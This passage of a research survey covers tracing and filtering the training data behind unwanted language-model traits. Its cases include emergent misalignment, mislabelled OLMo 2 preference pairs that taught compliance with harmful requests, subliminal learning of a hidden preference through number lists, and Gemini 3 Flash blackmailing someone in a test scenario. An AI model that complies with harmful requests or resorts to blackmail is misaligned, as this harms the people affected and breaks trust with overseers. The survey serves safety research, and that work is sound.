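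The paper's published examples of career advice fit the finding about overconfidence. One of the ten most influential answers tells a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer to rely "solely" on natural instincts and spend six months watching home-renovation programmes. Six of the ten tell the user to do one thing "solely", "exclusively" or "only", while none of the ten least influential answers does. One of the least influential answers recommends practising sales pitches with friends, which is decent advice for someone moving into sales. Twenty examples are too few to establish a pattern, but anyone with the full ranking could count such words in all 5,900 answers.

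In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that training data written as code caused 52.5 per cent less misalignment than the same content written as conversation, on average across their models and datasets. In one conversation, a user asks what music the model likes, and it says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence.

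Li and colleagues attribute this to how close the training data is to the test questions in the original model's activations. They took 822 prompts from a public chatbot site and measured the distance between each prompt's activation and the average activation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more "evil" answers to the nearer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They grouped the prompts by distance in bins of up to 20, which smooths out much of the variation between individual prompts. For the three advice datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which makes an evil answer easier to give. The effects of distance and open-endedness are therefore hard to separate for those datasets, although the insecure-code dataset showed no strong link between the two.

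*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also finds that misalignment appears more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar functional structure and leave room for a coherent harmful answer.

These results explain differences between datasets better than differences within one. All the examples in the career dataset are requests for career advice, so their format can't account for the ranking. Distance might still contribute, since some career questions are probably closer than others to the 44 test questions. Ranking the examples by that distance and running a removal test would show whether it does, and would also provide the comparison with an activation-based method that the experiment lacks.

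### Masking tokens instead of deleting examples

If the harm lies in how an answer is phrased, deleting the whole answer removes more than necessary. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) keeps every example but stops the model from learning particular tokens. It scores the data without gradients, using only a few forward passes to compute the probability of each token in an existing answer.

They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had misaligned with a LoRA adapter trained on bad medical advice. Let ℓᵢ(λ) be the log-probability of answer token i when a fraction λ of the adapter's change is added to the original model. The token's score is

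score(i) = ℓᵢ(1) − ℓᵢ(0)

A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 scores ln 4, or about 1.39, while one that rises from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05. A second score uses the change in log-probability at a quarter of the adapter's strength, which approximates the slope at λ = 0. That slope is the dot product of the gradient of the token's log-probability and the adapter's whole change to the parameters. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.81.

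TAME's score is related to gradient similarity, but it compares each token with everything the model learned in fine-tuning instead of with a query made of misaligned answers. The calculation doesn't refer to misalignment and would work equally well on a model fine-tuned on recipes. The score therefore doesn't estimate a token's influence on misalignment, and its usefulness as a filter has to be judged by the retraining test.

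Masud and Parvez scored the 409,330 answer tokens in 6,849 medical examples. The top 5 per cent of tokens accounted for 32 per cent of the total positive score. The top 1 per cent included few medical terms, while words that express assurance or generality, such as "completely", "perfectly", "solely" and "safe", made up 2.4 times their usual share.

They then fine-tuned a new, smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the same text, with the loss set to zero for the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest scores. The masked tokens stayed in the text as context, but the model was not trained to produce them. As a control, they masked an equal number of tokens at random. They repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5, using a 7-billion-parameter model to score the tokens and a 1.5-billion-parameter one for the new training. Each trained model gave 100 answers to each of eight non-medical questions, and GPT-4o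 judged them:

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B, misaligned answers (95% interval) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, misaligned answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All tokens | 8.6% (3.0–14.9) | 4.5% (1.8–7.4) |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% (2.9–14.8) | 6.4% (2.4–11.0) |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) | 0.1% (0.0–0.6) |

Masking the top tokens nearly eliminated misalignment in both models. Llama's misaligned answers fell from 69 to 3 out of 800, and Qwen's from 36 to 1. Random masking did not reliably reduce misalignment. Each condition had only one training run, and the intervals don't cover variation between runs, so the exact ratios mean little, though the direction of the effect is clear enough.

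Its cause is less clear. The new model may have stayed aligned because it learned little from the data at all. The random mask doesn't rule this out, because it matches the number of masked tokens but not how much they would have taught the model. Predictable tokens can't score highly, since a probability of 0.9 has little room to rise, and the scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how unlikely each token was under the original model. The top 10 per cent of tokens held half of the positive score, so masking the top 40 per cent removed well over half of what the adapter had taught, while a random mask would remove about 40 per cent.

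Masud and Parvez acknowledge the mismatch but offer evidence that the model learned the medical content. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, on 200 bad answers held out of training. Perplexity on the assurance and generality words was 3.7 times as high with the top tokens masked as with random masking, but perplexity on medical words was only 1.3 times as high. They infer that the model learned the medical vocabulary without the unwarranted certainty.

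This is suggestive, but medical words seldom scored highly, so the mask probably left more of them in the loss. The comparison also omits the model before fine-tuning, whose perplexity on medical words would show how much there was to learn. The judge rated the masked Llama model close to the model before fine-tuning, at 93.5 against 95.2 for alignment and 87.4 against 87.9 for coherence. Masud and Parvez leave to future work a random mask matched for surprise, which would test whether the choice of tokens matters beyond the amount of learning removed.

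The role of confident phrasing is also uncertain. When Masud and Parvez compared the top tokens only with equally surprising tokens, words of assurance and generality remained over-represented in Llama, but most of the excess disappeared in Qwen. Masking still worked in both models, so it does not seem to depend on that excess.

Token scores were more consistent across model families than Paulo and colleagues' example scores, with a correlation of 0.72 between Llama and Qwen. But two models can assign low probability to the same words even if different examples cause misalignment in each, so this correlation does not justify using one model to estimate influence for another.

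TAME needs only three forward passes to score each example, but it also needs a model already fine-tuned on the data. Nobody has compared it with deleting examples on the same model. A fair comparison would use a dataset from which the model can also learn something useful, because masking is meant to keep the useful part of each example, and a dataset of only bad medical advice has very little worth keeping.

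## Real post-training datasets where filtering reduced harm

Researchers in the removal tests so far knew where the harmful data was because someone had written it to be harmful. But a developer who notices an unwanted trait in a finished model usually has a large dataset assembled for ordinary purposes, with no labels showing which examples caused the trait. Three studies have filtered datasets of this kind: the preference data behind OLMo 2, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, and people's choices between pairs of summaries.

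### Mislabelled preferences in OLMo 2

The clearest success is Xiao and Aranguri's work on OLMo 2 7B, which learned in preference training to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a harmless instruction about length or style. In their test, 7.63 per cent of its answers to such requests were harmful. The rate varied widely between requests, and on one request 95 of 100 answers complied. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has the same fault, with a rate of 25 per cent. Ordinary users often add such instructions, but a safety test that leaves them out would miss the fault.

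The cause lies in how the Allen Institute built its 378,341 preference pairs. Models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and a random choice from the rest the rejected one. When the prompt was a harmful request, some models refused and others complied. GPT-4o sometimes gave the higher grade to an answer that complied, and the resulting pairs trained OLMo 2 to comply.

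In the five pairs that the trait vector ranks highest, the accepted answer complies and the rejected answer refuses. The requests, as Xiao and Aranguri summarise them, include crude comedy about a real athlete, sexual stories about fictional characters and a poem mocking a public figure's looks. The five lowest-ranked pairs have the opposite labels, and in one the accepted answer refuses to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The dataset therefore trained the model both to comply with and to refuse fairly similar requests, many of them tasteless rather than dangerous.

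The grading may also explain why adding an instruction to a harmful prompt can trigger compliance. The top-ranked prompts often contain detailed instructions about tone and format, which a refusal cannot follow. If the rubric rewarded following instructions, GPT-4o would have preferred compliance most often on harmful prompts with many instructions, and OLMo 2 could have learned to treat an added instruction as a reason to comply. Nobody has tested this explanation. A simple check would be to compare how often the accepted answer complies on harmful prompts with and without formatting instructions.

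### Deleting pairs and switching their labels

Xiao and Aranguri compared three ways of ranking the pairs. The first is cosine similarity with their trait vector, which they call a probing vector. The second is LESS, adapted to the loss used in preference training, with a query built from the same 150 prompts as the vector. The third is a text-based filter, in which GPT-5-mini rates the toxicity of both answers in each pair and ranks the pairs by the difference.

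For each ranking they either deleted the top pairs or switched their labels, so that the rejected answer became the accepted one. They then repeated the preference training from the beginning. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, compared with 7.63 per cent for the unmodified data:

| Ranking | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
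|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Trait vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Of the three rankings, the trait vector did best with 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the dataset. Deleting those pairs cut the harmful rate by 63 per cent, and switching them cut it by 78 per cent. Once the vector existed, this ranking needed about a tenth of the computation of either of the other two. With only 3,000 deletions, the vector did worst of the three.

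All three rankings clearly beat random removal in most conditions, but the order among them is much less certain because each figure comes from one training run. At 30,000 deletions, the vector led the judge by only 0.75 points, half the spread among the three random removals. LESS came within a quarter of a point of the vector's best deletion result while deleting only 12,000 pairs.

With LESS, the harmful rate then rose from 3.10 per cent after 12,000 deletions to 5.78 per cent after 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for examples less similar to the query, whereas similarity between activations stays reliable further down the ranking. But a noisy ranking would only make the extra 18,000 deletions close to random, and random deletion has little effect. For the rate to rise by 2.7 points, many of those extra pairs would have to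 be ones that taught refusal. Switching them should then have done even more damage than deleting them, yet switching the same 30,000 pairs gave a rate of 2.51 per cent. One unusual training run would explain the figures at least as well, and repeating the run with other random seeds would settle it.

Switching and deletion should be measured against different baselines. Switching 30,000 labels at random lowered the harmful rate to 4.96 per cent. The harmful behaviour comes from preference training, so weakening that training in any way can bring the model back towards its earlier, safer state. The vector's reduction from switching is 67 per cent when measured against random switching, down from 78, and its reduction from deletion is 57 per cent when measured against random removal, down from 63. Switching still reduces harm more than deletion, but by 10 percentage points instead of 15.

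The capability tests also show the effect of weaker preference training. GSM8K tests school mathematics and IFEval tests instruction-following, and higher scores are better on both. XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe requests, so lower scores are better.

| Model | GSM8K | IFEval | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 53.8 | 65.2 | 14.4 |
| Unmodified preference data | 72.5 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
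| 30,000 random pairs deleted | 72.0 | 70.6 | 8.8 |
| 30,000 pairs deleted by trait vector | 72.9 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| 30,000 random pairs switched | 68.5 | 73.5 | 10.8 |
| 30,000 pairs switched by trait vector | 68.2 | 73.7 | 11.2 |

Deleting pairs had almost no side effects. Switching their labels lowered the mathematics score by about four points and made the model refuse more safe requests, whether the pairs were chosen with the vector or at random. These side effects therefore come from how many labels were reversed, rather than which ones. A developer would have to decide whether a further 1.2-point fall in harmful answers justifies them.

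Switching 3,000 pairs had less effect than deleting them for all three rankings. This is surprising because, at the start of preference training, a pair and its switched version have gradients of equal size and opposite direction. Deleting a mislabelled pair removes a push towards compliance, while switching it also adds a push towards refusal, so switching should have about twice the effect. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise. Mistakes in the ranking could also explain the result, since switching a correctly labelled pair does more harm than deleting it. But mistakes should be more common further down the ranking, which would make switching look worse at 30,000 pairs instead of better.

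*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) supports the general idea of correcting answers instead of discarding them. The researchers studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no answer. They found that rewriting the responses in examples chosen by influence changed the behaviour much more than deleting those examples or giving them more weight. Rewriting examples chosen by projection worked about as well when the new responses discouraged abstention, but much less well when they encouraged it. Many examples with a high projection probably showed abstention already, so rewriting them to encourage it could add little. In OLMo 2's data, the top-ranked pairs favoured the wrong answer, which left plenty of room for correction.

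### Deleting everything from certain source models

Xiao and Aranguri knew which of the 20 models wrote each answer in the OLMo 2 data, so they could also look for the models that were the source of the fault. For example, InternLM 2.5 20B wrote 24,355 accepted answers, and 1.87 per cent of them were in the vector's top 3,000 pairs, compared with an average of about 0.8 per cent for the whole dataset. For each ranking, they found the four most over-represented models and deleted every pair in which any of them had written either answer.

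This gave the lowest harmful rate in the study, 1.17 per cent, with no loss on GSM8K. It used the ranking variant that scores each pair by its best match among the 150 separate vectors. Using the averaged vector to choose the four models gave a rate of 2.33 per cent, compared with 3.03 per cent using the judge and 3.28 per cent using LESS.

These deletions were much larger than the earlier ones. The most effective one removed the data from four models that had written 92,622 of the accepted answers, about a quarter of the dataset, along with pairs in which they had written only the rejected answer. The four models picked by the judge had written about 32,000 accepted answers. The two largest deletions gave the two lowest rates, and the study did not test removing four models at random, so part of the improvement may come from the amount of data removed. The set of models removed also differed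 across the four rankings. The result shows that deleting by source can work, but it is weak evidence about which models' data caused the harm.

### Finding a fault that nobody is looking for

All these rankings start from a known fault. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to discover faults by comparing the model's behaviour on random prompts before and after preference training. The prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They calculated the similarity between each change in behaviour and a random sample of training pairs, then grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. One group reflected the use of bold text, which was about six times as frequent after training, and another reflected longer replies to greetings. A third contained the mislabelled pairs and harmful requests that the model had begun to answer.

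The paper presents the fault as a discovery of this method. In an account published by Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, Xiao and Aranguri say they first noticed it in LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts with this format, and they do not claim that grouping alone would have found it. The groups mix such prompts with plain harmful requests, so they show that compliance increased but not what triggers it. The method also pointed to a weakness in OLMo 3 7B, whose rate of harmful answers to certain role-play prompts rose from 39.3 to 70.0 per cent during preference training. Xiao and Aranguri did not filter that model's data, so the retraining evidence covers only one fault in one model.

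### Choosing the safest conversations in OASST1

Harmful data was much rarer in OASST1, the real dataset that Kowal and colleagues filtered. Also called the OpenAssistant Conversations corpus, it contains more than 10,000 branching conversations written and annotated by people, and about 2 to 3 per cent of its data is toxic. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part. They didn't use the newer Qwen2.5 because its base model already followed instructions well and would have had little to learn from the conversations.

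They ranked the conversations by estimated contribution to the evil trait and trained models on only the safest ones. They measured capability with a benchmark of multi-turn conversation:

| Training data | Evil score (0 to 100) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.5 | 38 |
| All of it | About 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5 per cent by vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The vector filter kept the whole gain in capability and avoided about five-sixths of the rise in the evil score, the best result of the methods Kowal and colleagues tried. Concept Influence did slightly worse than classical influence functions on the smallest subsets, though the difference was within the error bars. It did better than them once the subset exceeded 10 per cent of the data.

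Compared with training on all the data, the filter lowered the evil score by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. One extremely malicious answer in every 43 would produce an average score of 2.3, so a few answers could account for much of the difference.

The comparison with the full dataset also doesn't isolate the effect of choosing safer conversations, because the filtered model trained on only a twentieth as many. Kowal and colleagues observe that capability rises and safety falls as the amount of data grows, so training on any small subset would probably lower the evil score. They don't mention a model trained on a random 5 per cent of the data, and its score is hard to guess. If the evil score rose in proportion to the amount of data, the random subset would give about 0.6, slightly lower than the filtered model's score. If it rose as quickly as capability did, reaching its full value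 with 5 per cent of the data, the random subset would give 2.3, and the whole reduction would be due to the filter's choice of conversations.

The capability score has a similar problem. Training on 5 per cent of the dataset teaches a model to follow instructions as well as training on all of it, so the dataset is highly redundant for this purpose, and a random 5 per cent might do equally well. Alternatively, conversations that point away from malice may be unusually polite and helpful, so that the vector filter selects for quality as well as safety. Comparing the filter's scores with people's quality ratings of the conversations would test this.

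Comparing filters with one another avoids the problem because their subsets are the same size. In that comparison, the vector filter did at least as well as methods that take about twenty times as long. This helps in choosing between filters, but it doesn't establish how much filtering itself reduces harm. A standard removal test would be more informative about that. Since 2 to 3 per cent of the data is toxic, a developer would hope to delete roughly that share and keep the rest, whereas this test discards 95 per cent, nearly all of it harmless.

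### Pruning noisy choices between summaries

Preference data can also contain errors unrelated to harm. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, cite an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of preference data is noisy. They tried to remove such noise from TL;DR, a dataset released by OpenAI in which crowd workers chose the better of two summaries of the same text. Their model was a *reward model*, which learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. Developers use reward models to train language models on human preferences.

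They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA on about 8,500 pairs. They estimated influence with conjugate gradient, an iterative method also used by Koh and Liang. This was practical because the adapter had only about 1.2 million parameters. The query was the model's average loss on 100 held-out pairs, so the examples ranked most harmful were those expected to make its choices less accurate. The test measures label noise, not whether a model is malicious or sycophantic.

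Deleting the 10 per cent of pairs ranked as most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5 per cent, the best result at any deletion size, but the gain over the full dataset was not statistically significant. If the 1.5 per cent means percentage points, it is 15 more correct choices among 1,000 test pairs. With 15 per cent of the data deleted, the model was about as accurate as with all of it.

Gradient similarity did no better than random removal at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Deleting the 30 per cent it ranked most helpful reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while deleting the same share as ranked by influence functions left accuracy at roughly 56 per cent. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias conclude that curvature matters for detecting harmful examples but less for detecting helpful ones. They speculate that helpful examples lie in flat regions,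 where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity and both methods should work.

Their own comparison of the rankings does not fit this account. The two methods' rankings agreed strongly on the worst examples but hardly better than chance on the best ones, where they should also have agreed if the Hessian made little difference to helpful examples. If both methods mostly selected the same harmful examples, deleting those examples should have produced similar models, so the advantage of influence functions at 10 per cent may well be due to chance. The result for helpful examples is firmer, because a gap of about six points is large for a test of 1,000 pairs.

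The model was reduced to guessing even with 70 per cent of its data left, possibly because Fein and Aranguiz-Dias had left out the original texts to save computation. The model saw only the two summaries in each pair, so it couldn't check which was more accurate and may have relied on a general feature such as length. Suppose that workers chose the longer summary in 65 of every 100 pairs, and that the model learned only this preference. Deleting 30 of those 65 pairs would leave 35 on each side and no preference to learn. Leaving out the texts also makes it harder to tell which choices are noise, because a worker who rightly rejected a fluent but false summary would appear to have made a mistake.

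### Conditions that favoured filtering

The three results get weaker in the order presented here, and differences between the datasets could explain why. In OLMo 2, the source of the trait was easy to identify with a ranking. The model barely showed the fault before preference training, so the preference data must have introduced it, and the errors all shifted the model in the same direction. Random mistakes by crowd workers shift a model in many directions and partly cancel out, which limits what deleting a tenth of them can achieve. OASST1 falls between these two cases. A small share of its data is toxic, which may or may not have caused the small rise in the evil score.

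The behaviour must also be common enough to measure. Xiao and Aranguri judged 12,000 answers from each model, and harm fell by several percentage points. In the other two studies, the effect was close to the limit of what the test could detect.

How well the trait direction fits the data may matter most. Xiao and Aranguri built their vector from harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, and the mislabelled pairs have the same form, with one answer that complies and one that refuses. Each pair's vector therefore represents little besides the choice between complying and refusing. The evil vector fits OASST1 less closely, because toxic remarks there need not resemble the malice of an evil persona. The TL;DR experiment used no trait direction, only an average gradient for accurate choices.

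A developer can check some of these conditions before a full retraining run by measuring the trait before and after the original training, steering the earlier model with the vector, and reading the top-ranked examples. In OLMo 2, steering induced the fault, and the top-ranked pairs had visibly wrong labels.

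## Real post-training behaviours that filtering did not remove

The fault in OLMo 2 came from a limited number of mislabelled pairs, but many model behaviours may have no such source. Rosser and Lee tried to trace seven behaviours of OLMo 3 7B to its fine-tuning data and found that filtering could clearly reduce only one of them, refusing harmful requests.

### Seven habits of OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee started from the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 checkpoint saved after *mid-training*, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. OLMo 3's mid-training covers 100 billion tokens and concentrates on mathematics, code, instruction-following and written-out reasoning. They then trained a LoRA adapter of rank 64 on about 25,000 examples, a 1 per cent sample of the Allen Institute's fine-tuning dataset that kept the same mix of categories.

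They chose behaviours that were stronger after fine-tuning than before it:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

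The researchers ranked the examples for each behaviour with the four filters they had checked on risky financial advice: EK-FAC, a probe, activation shift and a language-model judge. They then deleted the top 10 per cent (2,500 examples) or the top 25 per cent and retrained from the mid-training checkpoint.

No filter clearly beat random removal at either size, except on refusal, where the probe and the judge worked best. Filtering with the probe also seemed to remove references to ethical frameworks, but probably only because training had failed to turn the resulting model into an assistant. That model scored like the mid-training checkpoint on every other behaviour too.

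The result for validating feelings is the most surprising. Only 50 of the examples, about 0.2 per cent, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". A 10 per cent filter deletes fifty times that many, yet the retrained models told users just as often that their feelings were valid.

For the behaviour of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also deleted increasing amounts of the data, in the order the judge ranked the examples. The behaviour declined, but deleting examples at random reduced it just as fast.

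The judge may have performed worse because of its instructions, which were to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influences. These included deference, hedging and going along with false premises, which have little to do with bold text. But the other three filters didn't use these instructions, and they also failed.

### Training on code alone

Rosser and Lee next trained the same checkpoint on only the coding problems, and separately on only the reasoning and science problems. Few of these examples can have involved politics or a user's distress. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway:

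| Behaviour | A filter clearly beat random removal | After training on code or reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, China-friendly lean | No | Appeared |
| Bold text | No | Appeared, but less strongly |
| Validating feelings | No | Appeared, but less strongly |
| Refusing | Yes | Did not increase |

Filtering failed largely because a model can start presenting both sides after training on only code, so deleting the examples that present both sides can't be expected to stop it.

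Refusal behaved as a filterable trait should. Rosser and Lee added to the code-only data the quarter of the dataset that the probe or the judge ranked highest for refusal. Refusal returned and was higher than in the model trained without the top 10 per cent. Adding a random set of the same size would be a useful control, because a quarter of the full dataset also brings back many ordinary conversations.

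They also tried editing the data. Bold text is easy to find because the training answers mark it with double asterisks, so they removed the asterisks and retrained the model. The share of its answers that used bold did not fall.

### Two explanations

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. One is *diffuse teaching*, in which nearly every example teaches the behaviour slightly, so no small set of examples matters much. The other is *elicitation*. The checkpoint may already have learned an assistant character that uses bold text and presents both sides, and fine-tuning on almost any assistant data may bring that character out.

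They lean towards elicitation as the explanation for most of the behaviours. To test this, they had to account for the mid-training checkpoint being bad at conversation. A judge found only 14.5 per cent of its answers usable as assistant responses, compared with 49 per cent for their fine-tuned model. A checkpoint that strays from the question will seldom present both sides of it, even if it has learned to do so.

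They therefore began the checkpoint's reasoning with the word "Okay", a common opening in its training data, and separately counted only its usable answers. These corrections moved the checkpoint closer to the fine-tuned model on all seven behaviours, and closed the gap for some of them. A gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusing, the same three behaviours that code-only training produced weakly or not at all. The agreement between two quite different tests is good evidence that the other four behaviours come with acting as an assistant.

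Another test used answers from the Allen Institute's fine-tuned model. Rosser and Lee cut each answer off just before the behaviour appeared and had both that model and the checkpoint continue it. The checkpoint generally showed the behaviour, except for validating feelings and refusing. This test is weaker because the start of an answer can make the rest predictable. For example, if an answer stops after the case for one side, the case for the other side is a likely continuation.

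These tests suggest that fine-tuning taught the model to validate feelings, so elicitation doesn't explain why the behaviour was so hard to filter out. Sympathetic replies may teach the habit without using the phrase, or the filters may have missed the examples that mattered. Using a simple word search to delete every example with the phrase would help to tell which.

### Starting before mid-training

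The mid-training data includes Tülu 3, an earlier instruction dataset that the Allen Institute reused in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. Filtering the fine-tuning data may therefore leave similar examples in the mid-training data. One reader of the post commented that much of the mid-training data resembles the fine-tuning data, and Rosser and Lee replied that this was why they had repeated some experiments from a checkpoint saved before mid-training.

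If mid-training had supplied the assistant character, filtering should work better from the earlier checkpoint, and training on code alone should reproduce less of the behaviour. Both happened to some extent. Filtering was somewhat more effective on the two behaviours tested, presenting both sides and validating feelings, especially when 10 per cent of the data was deleted to reduce validating feelings. Code-only training also fell further short of full fine-tuning than it had from the later checkpoint.

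However, the retrained models with lower trait scores were often worse assistants too, so filtering may have removed less of the behaviour than the scores suggest. After four times as much fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours, so mid-training can't be their only source. Either the model learned them from the fine-tuning data, or it had already acquired some of the character in general pretraining. The "Okay" test can't show which explanation is right, because only 0.6 per cent of the earlier checkpoint's answers were usable, with or without the added word.

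### Objections and an attempted replication

The most direct challenge is to the bold-text result. A reader who tried to reproduce it with Claude's help reported that removing bold from the right data did reduce bold answers. According to the reader, Rosser and Lee had removed it only from the coding examples, although the post describes stripping it from the training data in general. The reader also found bold in 69 per cent of the mid-training checkpoint's answers, against Rosser and Lee's 29 per cent, and suggested that different test questions might explain the gap. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways and asked for the code. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the bold-text experiment is poor evidence for either explanation.

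Another commenter had worked on an experiment in which a hidden preference survived the deletion of every example that looked suspicious. The commenter suspected the same effect here, with features that evoke a particular character spread across the text in ways nobody can interpret. On this view, the diffuse-teaching and elicitation explanations are both true, because many weak signals together select a character the model already knows. One of the post's authors found this reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning but had a simpler explanation for the hidden preference. In the case of a preference for Catholicism, the author suspected that an expert on Catholicism could see that each example slightly favoured it.

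The experiment also uses only 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data, and about half of the resulting model's answers are usable, compared with 98 per cent for the published OLMo 3 model. A short training run may mostly teach a model to act as an assistant, which would make elicited behaviours look more important than they are in a finished model. The full dataset could teach more specific habits, some of which might be easier to filter, but a filter would also have to find a hundred times as many examples of each habit.

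Each behaviour had only 100 test questions, so for a yes-or-no measure such as the use of bold, the difference between two models has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The results rule out the large reductions that Rosser and Lee expected, but a filter could still have beaten random removal by a few points.

Their results also don't apply to filtering pretraining data, as they agreed when a reader raised the point. If the assistant character comes from pretraining or mid-training, a developer might have to filter the data used in those stages.

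### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Diffuse teaching is easier to study when the data has no visible connection to the trait. In *subliminal learning*, a teacher model with some trait writes training data on an unrelated subject, and a student model picks up the trait from that data. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to prefer a particular animal and had them write short lists of numbers. Students trained on the numbers named that animal as their favourite more often.

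The lists were scored with EK-FAC and two versions of gradient similarity, and students were trained on each tenth of the ranking, for three animals in each of three models. Whole lists were hard to rank. The top tenth produced much more of the preference than the bottom tenth in Qwen 2.5 3B, but the difference was small in Llama 3.2 1B. In OLMo 3 7B, no method was distinguishable from chance except when the animal was a dog.

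Scoring individual tokens worked better. When the loss covered only the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest, Qwen learned as strong a preference for dogs as it did from the whole dataset. EK-FAC separated the top and bottom 10% of tokens in every combination of model and animal, though the size of the gap varied widely. Gradient similarity was much less reliable and had no statistically significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

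In most settings, the stronger signal came from *divergence tokens*, the places where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. They make up about 10 per cent of the data. Finding them requires several teachers with other preferences, which a developer faced with an unexplained trait is unlikely to have.

A behaviour can be spread over nearly all the examples and still depend on a small part of the text. Suppose each example is a list of 30 tokens, 3 of which carry the preference. All the lists then contribute equally, so no ranking of lists can beat random removal, but masking those 3 tokens in every list would remove the cause. Rosser and Lee filtered only whole examples, so their results don't show whether masking tokens would have worked.

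Subliminal learning in this strict sense is unlikely to have caused OLMo 3's habits. It normally requires the teacher and the student to start from the same parameters, and QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which wrote OLMo 3's fine-tuning answers, belong to other model families. But a teacher can also pass on habits through ordinary features of its answers.

### Replacing Gemini's answers

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how a teacher model's behaviours spread in Gemini. The team focused on supervised fine-tuning because of the results in its earlier post, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the released models on safety tests. A reader asked how the models scored before fine-tuning, and without that comparison the results can't show how much of the behaviour comes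 from pretraining.

In June 2026 the team followed this with Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*. It is not fully independent of Rosser and Lee's work, because Josh Engels, who wrote it, also helped to supervise their project. The post examines three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- **Negative emotion.** Testers repeatedly tell the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
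- **Date confusion.** The model summarises documents from 2026, and a judge counts how often it doubts that the year is really 2026. The test has 800 prompts.
- **Blackmail.** The model gets an opportunity to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario.

The team compared Gemini's fine-tuning with OLMo 3's, which does not produce these traits. They trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash several times on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's data, changing only the model that had written the answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but largely disappeared with OLMo 3's original answers. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave a similar contrast. The answers must therefore be the main cause of both traits. Negative emotion depended much less on which model wrote the answers, and it fell when the prompts changed.

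The team then looked for the answers responsible. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts on which either set of answers mentioned a date, and for blackmail the 540 on which either set involved role-play. They changed the data for those prompts in three ways:

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | The trait appeared |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | The trait did not appear |
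| Deleted | Gemini's answers | The trait remained, almost unchanged |

So 5 to 7 per cent of the answers were enough to cause each trait, and replacing them was enough to prevent it, but deleting them did almost nothing. Without the date prompts, the model has no examples of how to treat a date, so it extends the habits it learned from Gemini's other answers. OLMo's answers provide examples of a model accepting the date. This fits the work on abstention, in which rewriting influential answers changed a model more than deleting them.

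The post starts from seven hypotheses about why filters fail. Its experiments count against several of them, at least for date confusion and blackmail:

| Hypothesis | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples of the trait, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| The answers pass on the trait by subliminal learning | Unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters |
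| Fine-tuning tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts a Gemini character learned in pretraining | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The model infers from the remaining answers what kind of assistant it is, and that kind has the trait | Mild support, because the traits grew gradually as random Gemini answers replaced OLMo's |
| The prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely as the main cause, because changing only the answers changed the traits, but possible for negative emotion |
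| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers are | Unlikely for the same reason |
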